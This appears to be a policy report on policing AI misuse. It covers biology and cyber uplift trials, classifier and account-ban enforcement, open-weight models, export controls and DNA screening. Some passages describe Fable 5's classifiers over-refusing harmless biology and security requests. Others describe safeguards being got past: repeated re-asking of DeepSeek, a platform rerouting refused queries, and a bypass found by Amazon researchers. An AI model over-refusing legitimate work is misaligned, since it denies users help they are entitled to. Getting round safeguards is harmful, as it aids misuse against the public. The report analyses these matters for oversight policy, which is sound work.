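| GPT-4 | 100 people | Questions about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| Unnamed models, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | A controlled trial | Written plans | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| Several 2025 models | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
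| Mid-2025 models | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completion |

The results have grown with newer models, except in the laboratory. The 4.16 figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did coding tasks. The sample is small, and answering questions is very different from growing a virus.

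The laboratory trial is the best evidence on what people can do in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

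Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people finished, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

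People disagree about why the models didn't help more. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A lack of book knowledge therefore didn't seem to be the obstacle. If the obstacle is hands-on skill, better models will add little.

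Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge this. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 (21 percent) had completed the task, which suggested poor bench skills. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could work, and the 12 successes are 41 percent of that group.

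Much of the failure therefore came before the bench work, at a stage where a model should be able to help, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, and that those who chose correctly may have been more able. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but only a repeat of the trial could measure it.

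Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. However, about 19 in 20 participants in the trial failed to finish in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and nobody trying to stop them. That still puts p at around 0.05 for the laboratory steps, which is high in the formula. A real attacker would need to do much more than those steps, which lowers p, but could also take longer and might have training, which would raise it. The biosecurity review points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and a trial of novices can't measure how much that matters.

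The size of any uplift also depends on the comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices more with a written plan than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. People using Beam scored lower. This is a sensible way to measure what one release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can honestly report almost no uplift while the help available to everyone keeps growing.

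### Uplift in cyberattacks

Evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because testers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The international report said in February 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed, but that finding is out of date.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for these tests. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through one that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes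 All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its last run stopped by an unrelated fault.

A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20, and every run attacked the same network. Tests on real products show a less complete advance. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. The model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30 percent of the medium ones, up from 15 percent.

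Actual attacks have changed less than the tests. On 3 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that software makers were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible if the rise came partly from attackers using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, though the NCSC may also have received more reports in between.

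The NCSC traced the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. AISI, by contrast, tested the strongest models with their safeguards switched off. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". AI seems mainly to have raised the speed and scale of this autumn's attacks, which makes them resemble spam. Whether criminals get the abilities that AISI measured depends on how well those models' safeguards hold against ordinary users, and on how soon similar models become available without safeguards.

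## Can AI companies keep policing the models they run themselves?

A company that runs its own model is in much the same position as an email provider. Every request passes through its computers, and it can refuse one without asking a court or finding out who sent it. Only a few companies run the strongest models, so control over access to them is concentrated.

AI companies do a great deal to police the models they run themselves. Anthropic reported closing 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

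This doesn't show that misuse grew more than sixteenfold, because the 2025 page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also counts breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms and of its rules about where people may use its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran, and resellers open thousands of accounts to supply customers there, so many closures may have nothing to do with dangerous requests. Anthropic publishes no breakdown of the closures. It reported in June that, among the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, it had enough detail to study 832.

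### From a request to a closed account

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. They also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. If a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model usually answers instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past a classifier will then often get only harmless requests in that margin answered. A wider margin makes the safeguards harder to defeat, but it also blocks more innocent users.

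Other checks come later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators start from a flag or a tip, study an account's activity, try to work out who is behind it, and close it along with any related accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the classifiers.

AI companies also match uploaded pictures against lists of known CSAM. This older method, called hash matching, produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about five-sixths. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018.

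### A million false alarms

Matching has no equivalent for most other misuse, so companies depend on classifiers, and the rarity of serious misuse makes that difficult. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in ten million is malicious. That is 100 malicious conversations. A classifier that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will find 99, along with about a million innocent ones:

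99 ÷ (99 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.01 percent

Only about one flag in 10,000 is correct, even though the classifier is very accurate. In the earlier example of known abuse pictures, about 90 percent of flags were correct, partly because matching made only one mistake per million pictures and partly because there were 10,000 pictures to find. Even if a classifier for conversations made mistakes as rarely as matching, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 9 percent of its flags would be correct.

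A company can cope by checking in stages. Suppose a larger, slower model rereads everything that the first classifier flags, and a third program then looks at the account's other recent conversations. Each of these later stages keeps 95 percent of the malicious cases and 1 percent of the innocent ones:

| After this stage | Malicious conversations left | Innocent conversations left |
|---|---|---|
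| Fast classifier checks everything | 99 | 1,000,000 |
| Larger model rereads the flags | 94 | 10,000 |
| Program checks the account's history | 89 | 100 |

If a person then spends 15 minutes on each remaining case, the company needs about six full-time reviewers, compared with about 31,000 without the two middle stages. But with those stages, the system misses 11 malicious conversations a day instead of one.

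The calculation assumes that errors at each stage are independent. But a virology student's question might look alarming to all three programs for the same reason. If each later stage wrongly flagged 10 percent of the innocent cases it received instead of 1 percent, the reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms a day, and the company would need more than 300 reviewers.

Staging also lets a company match its response to the strength of its evidence. Sending a million innocent conversations to a weaker model affects one conversation in a thousand, and most of those users still get an answer. Closing the accounts of a million innocent users a day, or reporting them to the police, would be indefensible.

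Anthropic still bans some users by mistake. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed against a ban, and 42,000 of them (about 11 percent) won. Successful appeals were less than half a percent of all account closures, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate, because honest users may give up or switch to another company, and fraudulent resellers have little reason to appeal.

### What the companies find, and what they can't see

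The most detailed evidence comes from the companies' own threat reports, which describe cases chosen for being unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes espionage, extortion, surveillance, scams and biology. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight. Enforcement limited the damage but came too late for those victims.

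AI companies can miss a scam if they check each conversation on its own. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, and the apps charged the users for messages. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single exchange showed that the users thought they were talking to humans. Other companies' models handled the pictures and suggested replies to paid staff, so no one provider saw the whole operation.

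OpenAI has the same problem. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with another company's model. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network only after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

Sometimes a company sees an influence operation's internal reports but little of the campaign itself. In October 2026 OpenAI closed the accounts of a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them making campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the operation, but the operators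 had reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

The biology cases are the best test of whether bans last. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic closed the accounts and told other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

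The ban therefore failed to keep the operator out, but the classifiers did better. In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with its weakest models, because stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits what those models could do in other tests.

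Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of a company trying to copy them. It may have missed some, and Fable had been public for only about two months of the period. But one piece of evidence suggests the safeguards worked. Researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

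### Checking the person as well as the request

The same question can come from a defender or an attacker, so companies have started asking users for evidence of who they are. OpenAI restricts some hacking-related abilities to members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals must show government identification and pass bank-style background checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 2026, according to OpenAI, they have also had to log in with a physical security key, which makes it much harder for a thief to use a member's account.

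Anthropic has similar programmes for security teams and life scientists. It offers its strongest model only to organisations it has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It can also require ordinary users to prove their identity if it suspects they are reselling access or working from a country it doesn't serve.

These checks would stop a stranger with a false name, but they may not stop a qualified scientist doing worrying work for a government. Anthropic says the people in its five biology cases were working scientists, and it does not claim they intended harm. Some would probably have passed an identity check. To catch them, a software company would also have to judge their employers and projects, which it has little experience doing.

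Such schemes also exclude people who can't easily prove they belong to a respectable institution, such as independent security researchers and scientists at small foreign laboratories. This will matter more as models improve and companies restrict more abilities.

### When safeguards cost customers

The comparison with spam is limited because a spam filter protects the mail provider's own customers, whereas a safeguard against bioweapons inconveniences an AI company's customers to protect strangers. One would therefore expect AI companies to work hardest against misuse that also hurts them or their clients, such as stolen login details or rivals copying their models, and to face constant pressure to loosen their other safeguards.

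Fable 5's first three months provided much evidence on this question. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, and users who were wrongly blocked complained immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it refused "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to The Context (2026). The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" triggered the biology safeguard, as reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

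A small test by seconds0 supports them. Fable's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, including every one on high-school biology and 73 percent of those on virology. It blocked none in mathematics or philosophy, and an older Claude model answered all 120. The test covered only one version of the classifier at one moment, but a classifier that blocks high-school biology more often than virology evidently identifies dangerous questions poorly.

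Anthropic had also hidden some safeguards that limited help with building rival AI models, so users could not tell when their answers were restricted. After a backlash, it made the safeguards visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Visible safeguards let users rephrase the question or complain when a classifier intervenes.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the biology classifier in August cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted. For its next release, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity but reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

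This could be a retreat under pressure or a better classifier, and the 85 percent figure doesn't show which. Raising the score at which the classifier blocks a request would also reduce false alarms, but it would let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests. It could settle the question by publishing the share of harmful requests that each version missed on the same set of test questions.

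Users still bear some of the costs, because Anthropic bills them for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer. Anthropic says this discourages coordinated attempts to defeat the classifier, and that false alarms are rarest in the categories it charges for. Even so, a biologist whose harmless question is blocked can be charged for it.

The sharpest conflict was over stored data. A patient attacker can spread a task over many conversations and accounts, so the third stage in the example above works only if the company keeps conversations for a while. Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data. In June it began requiring them to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5. Banks, law firms and others with confidential material objected.

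On 19 August OpenAI promised to continue offering zero data retention, under which it stores none of a customer's data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across conversations while the customer keeps control of them. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem unless the customer shares the content.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for eligible businesses, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Software scans them and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable with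 no data retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't large businesses.

The timing suggests that competition mattered, although Anthropic credits discussions with more than 100 customers, and both may have contributed. The new design works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants to know. It is much weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer, because the warning goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic's biology report, published the same month, described a platform that had hidden its content by using a service with no storage, and listed data retention among the "necessary ingredients" of safe access. Much now depends on how carefully Anthropic decides which businesses are eligible.

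### No duty to report, and no one to report to

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Canada. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI later wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had not seen credible and imminent planning, its threshold for alerting them. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her, Canadian Press (2026) reported.

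The case looks damning in hindsight, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it closed whose owners never hurt anyone. With a lower threshold for reporting, OpenAI would have sent the police those names too. German police already get many CSAM tips about lawful conduct, and an angry conversation is much harder to judge than a picture.

American law requires providers to report CSAM they know about, but it imposes no similar duty to report a user who seems to be planning violence or a dangerous experiment, so companies choose their own threshold for those cases. A legal duty can greatly affect what a company does. For example, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible CSAM so that staff can review and report them, even for customers whose other data it promises never to keep.

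A reporting duty would need an organisation to receive the reports, as NCMEC does for CSAM. The closest existing equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* says this includes information on biological and advanced cyber threats. But sharing is voluntary and mainly between companies, not with police.

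AI companies seem to cooperate most easily when they are the victims. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese firms copying their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD. A shared list of dangerous users would be harder to justify. It would help against people who move to another provider after a ban, but if one company closed an account by mistake, its owner could lose access to every provider.

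The legal basis for monitoring is also weak. Companies read conversations under their own terms of service, which they can change, as Anthropic did twice in three months. If Congress required them to look for suspects, that requirement would raise the same Fourth Amendment problem as compulsory CSAM scanning. Reading chats with an AI system can also expose medical, legal and family secrets, which checking images against a list of known ones does not.

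Governments can also push companies towards stricter safeguards, sometimes abruptly. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, because Amazon researchers had found a way to get past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic says weaker models, including a rival's, could do everything the researchers had got Fable to do.

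Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would rate techniques by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily others could find them. The scale would help governments respond proportionately, but it would not settle how many harmless questions a company should block or how long it should store conversations. On both points, a strict company risks losing customers to a laxer one.

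## Can enforcement survive once capable models can be downloaded?

Classifiers, account bans and identity checks all need a company between the user and the model, and a downloaded open-weight model has none. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them perfectly, nobody can recall the copies, and people run them on computers the developer can't see. A pirated film can be copied just as perfectly, but it does the studio little harm until it reaches an audience, which usually leaves a public link that somebody can report. Someone who asks a downloaded model to find a way into a hospital's network needs no audience, so they don't have to post anything that others could report.

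A downloaded model still has the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but that training only adjusted the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again, though often they don't need to. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), would help build working attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

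The futility claim is therefore stronger here than it is for CSAM or spam. One release permanently undoes every other developer's restraint for models of that strength. But this applies only to abilities that open models already have, so a lot depends on how far they lag behind closed models.

### Three months behind, or eight

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

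Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months for general ability. For hacking ability, it put the lag at six to seven months in October.
- AISI's estimate for hacking, published in July, was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

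The difference between public and private test results suggests that some open models do well partly because their developers prepared for the tests, so the three-month estimate of their lag is probably too short for real work. Raschka's method also leaves out models that the public can't use, such as the one Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 the best open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

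Most of the leading open models are Chinese. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which Chinese open models made up about 41 percent of global downloads over the previous year. Their developers have commercial reasons to publish their models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it ran out of computing capacity. If it published the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could.

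### When encryption counted as a weapon

The United States has already tried to stop software from crossing its borders. Until the late 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Software companies could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Netscape used 128-bit keys in its American browser but 40-bit keys in the international version. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the international version in eight days with about 120 workstations.

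In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Somebody put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, on the theory that letting foreigners download the program amounted to exporting a weapon. While a grand jury considered the case, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover printed books, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

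Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, because programmers read it to understand each other's ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, but it then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government changed the rules before that panel heard it.

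The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and anyone could publish source code online as long as they told the government where it was.

The export controls on encryption failed because they lacked moral condemnation, a chokepoint and bearable costs. Most people who encrypted anything were protecting something legitimate, such as a credit card number. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, so a foreign buyer didn't need an American seller. The costs fell on American software firms, which were losing sales and could lobby. The Bernstein case was also weakening the controls' legal basis. The controls did have organised support, since the National Security Agency and the FBI fought hard for them, and a target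 that was easy to recognise, since officials could count the bits in a key.

The controls did have an effect, because most people use whatever their software comes with. For most of the 1990s, people outside the United States browsed the web with weak encryption. This may not have been a good result, since some web servers still supported the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force browsers to use them.

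AI weights differ from encryption software in some ways that favour control. One person wrote PGP at home, while training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money, so only a few organisations can do it. The free speech argument against controls is also weaker, because people don't read weights to learn each other's ideas, though no appeals court has settled the question. Biological weapons are also condemned almost universally, as CSAM is. But foreign supply, which did most to defeat the encryption controls, already exists for AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and four months later the department said it would rescind it entirely.

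### The sites where people find models

Few people can train a model from scratch, but many can adapt an existing one. For most of the models counted in *Deepfakes on Demand*, someone took a general image generator, trained it a little further on photographs of one woman, and uploaded the result for others to use. Most people need a site that hosts and indexes these files to find one, and in 2025 that site was usually Civitai.

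Under pressure from payment firms, Civitai first banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and made material depicting real people harder to find and to earn money from (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor still cut it off, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer pay by card for memberships or the site's currency for generating images. The same month Civitai banned all models made to depict real people, citing the payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A rival, Tensor.Art, soon announced restrictions for the same reason.

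404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban partly failed, but if that count is roughly comparable with the one in *Deepfakes on Demand*, only about one deepfake model in seven reappeared there. Others probably moved to private channels, where strangers have more trouble finding them. Nobody has measured how many fewer images people made as a result of the ban, and anyone who already downloaded a model can still use it to make any number of them.

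Card firms had power over Civitai because it needed ordinary customers' money, as did the sellers of counterfeit software whom brand owners reported to Visa. They have much less power over Moonshot, which has investors and business customers, and none over a volunteer who shares files for free. Card firms also answer to nobody when they overreach. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes the same firms pushing shops to remove games that were unpleasant but harmed nobody.

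### A model file as contraband

Britain has gone further and made some model files themselves illegal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence if they received the file unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they possessed or supplied it without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. Under a standard safe harbour, an internet company that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it didn't know about it and removes it promptly after finding out.

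The offence isn't yet usable. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in August the government's legislation site still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. A parallel offence of making or supplying tools for fake intimate images of adults came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

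According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results to other offenders. The IWF found one web page linking to models of 128 named victims. The factsheet adds that the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it covers tools made or adapted to generate abuse images, not general models that somebody could misuse.

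That limit makes the offence workable, because a model trained to produce pictures of one abused child has no lawful use. Possession can therefore be a crime, as it is for the pictures. Detection will be harder, though. A reviewer can identify an illegal picture by looking at it, but can tell what a model is for only from its name, its training data or what it produces. Police could share exact hashes of known model files, but a little further training would change a file enough that it no longer matched. Most cases will probably begin with an arrest for something else and a search of the suspect's computer.

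An American version would face a constitutional problem. In October 2026, in the Wisconsin prosecution that a trial judge had cut back the year before, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real person (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). Judge John Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. If Americans may keep such images, a ban on keeping the tool that makes them is hard to defend, except for models built from pictures of real children.

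The approach doesn't extend to hacking or biology, where Parliament couldn't ban possession of a model file without also taking it from its lawful users.

### Chips are harder to copy

Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but running them takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon*. If compression shrinks each one to half a byte, then

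2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

That is about 45 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Running the model would take two servers with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips each, and each server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Few criminals will buy those. Most will rent time from a company that hosts the model, so once again a company can refuse them. But dozens of companies may host a popular open model, and a user who loses one account can go to the least careful of them. Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's comparable models.

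The hardware barrier is also temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that trend has held, restricting access to computing power adds perhaps a year to the delay from the lag in open models.

Governments have mostly restricted chips for another purpose, to slow the training of Chinese models. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed which chips can be sold. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and that summer it let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 on similar terms. Nvidia lobbied for these sales, as software firms had lobbied against the encryption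 controls.

Smugglers have got around the rules too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. Still, chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so customs officers can seize them in a way they could not seize copies of a model. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

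The controls probably account for some of the lag, though nobody can say how much. As a side effect, according to Huxiu's article, they pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models that run on domestic chips. Such models are also easier for everyone else to run. The controls may also encourage open release, because a developer short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, gains more from letting others host its model than one that can serve every customer itself.

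### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers who want to publish weights safely can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a list of terms and then a classifier to remove documents about biological threats from the training data, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. These models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about those topics and about as well on everything else.

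The researchers then trained the models on the missing material, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to uncover it, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to collect the missing material and train the model on it.

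Filtering has several limits. When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so filtering is less of an obstacle to someone with the right documents. The models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger one may be able to infer what the filter removed from the ordinary biology that remains. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can drop papers on enhancing viruses and keep most of biology, but hacking skill is largely programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

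Customers can also object to filtering. In November 2022 Stability AI released an image generator trained on data from which it had removed sexual images. Users complained that the model drew people badly, and within weeks the company released a version with a looser filter. Still, OpenAI removed some data on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons before training the open models it published in 2025. But filtering protects the public only if every leading open developer does it, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't suggest that Zhipu makes biological safety a priority.

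### Orders for DNA

Some dangerous projects can't be completed on a computer alone. Making a virus from its genetic sequence usually means buying synthetic DNA, which a limited number of companies make. Many of them check the customer and compare the order with databases of dangerous sequences, a little like hash matching. This screening works regardless of which model the customer used, if any.

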